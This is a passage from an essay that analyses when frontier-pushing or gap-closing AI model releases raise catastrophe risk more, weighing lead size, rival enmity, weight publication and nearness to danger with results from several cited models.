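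A foreign competitor would also undermine the result. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, which uses the same model, a racing foreign follower overtakes the slowed companies after 13.6 months. If the companies must stay ahead and can't increase safety research, their best option is to use 2.5 percent of their compute for capability research, which leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. More than half of that risk comes from the follower.

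Gan's paper is a working paper from November 2026. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output. His finding that private incentives favour too much speed agrees with older economic models of races, but the exact percentages have much weaker support.

### When is each kind of release worse?

Neither kind of release is always worse. The table shows how the comparison depends on five conditions, with the others held constant.

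| Condition | Frontier-pushing is worse if | Gap-closing is worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | The leader would not have spent its lead on safety | The follower takes away time the leader was using for safety |
| Enmity | Rivals can accept losing, so they stay careful | Rivals dread losing, unless the follower was about to gamble |
| Length of the advance | It lasts and brings later models forward | It is brief because a rival was about to match it |
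| Weights | The follower keeps its weights closed | The follower publishes weights that attackers could not otherwise get |
| Nearness to danger | The release takes the frontier into dangerous territory | The frontier is already dangerous but few people have access |

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a rough idea of how much the benefit of a lead depends on how the leader uses it. If the follower copies the leader half as fast, it needs 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch up with a halted leader. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 29 to 25 percent if the leader still pauses for only 12 months, and to 18 percent if it pauses for the full 14.9. More than half of the benefit of the longer lead therefore comes from the longer pause, so a gap-closing release does correspondingly less harm if the leader would have kept racing.

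The effect of narrowing a lead depends on the enmity between rivals. In the 2013 model, a leader takes every precaution as long as its lead is at least as large as its rivals' enmity. At an enmity of 0.4, a follower's release can cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.4 without reducing safety. At an enmity of 1, the same release raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 60 percent, which is equivalent to a 19-month advance if each month of preparation is worth 3 percent. The model is least convincing at high enmity because it leaves out followers that take dangerous shortcuts when they fall behind.

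A temporary frontier push is easier to outweigh than a lasting one. In the earlier example of a model that rivals would have matched three months later, the release added 0.006 to the cumulative hazard. If that hazard was 0.2, the increase is 3 percent, about a third of the increase from a lasting three-month advance. A loss of care can also be temporary, and a company that skips some tests once does less harm than one that shortens testing for all its later models.

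The effect of publishing a model's weights depends on who could have obtained the capability anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that well-resourced attackers need about 13 months on average to steal or copy a withheld model or otherwise obtain an equivalent, while ordinary defenders need about 17. After a year, the attackers have a 61 percent chance of having succeeded and the defenders 50 percent. Publishing the weights at the start would therefore raise the attackers' expected capability at that date by less than the defenders'. But opportunistic attackers with no other way to get the model would gain nearly all of its capability, and the developer could never recall the weights. Commey finds that publication, controlled access and early access for defenders can each be the best policy, depending on the inputs.

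Early access works only if defenders finish installing protection before attackers get a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders take six months on average, then under Commey's assumptions about attackers, defenders have a 52 percent chance of finishing in time when the weights come out after six months and a 35 percent chance when they come out after three. A follower that publishes early can therefore undermine a leader's careful release, even though the follower does not advance the frontier.

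The same jump can be harmless or serious depending on how close the frontier is to danger. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, suppose the frontier is 0.3 below the safety threshold, which rises at half the firms' top speed. Racing firms reach the threshold after 0.6 units of time, or after 0.4 if a release pushes the frontier up by 0.1. The push adds no risk if the firms stay on the threshold once they reach it, but if they keep racing, the dangerous period begins 0.2 units earlier. Once the frontier is above the threshold, a follower that matches it can add risk by widening access, though the model leaves this out.
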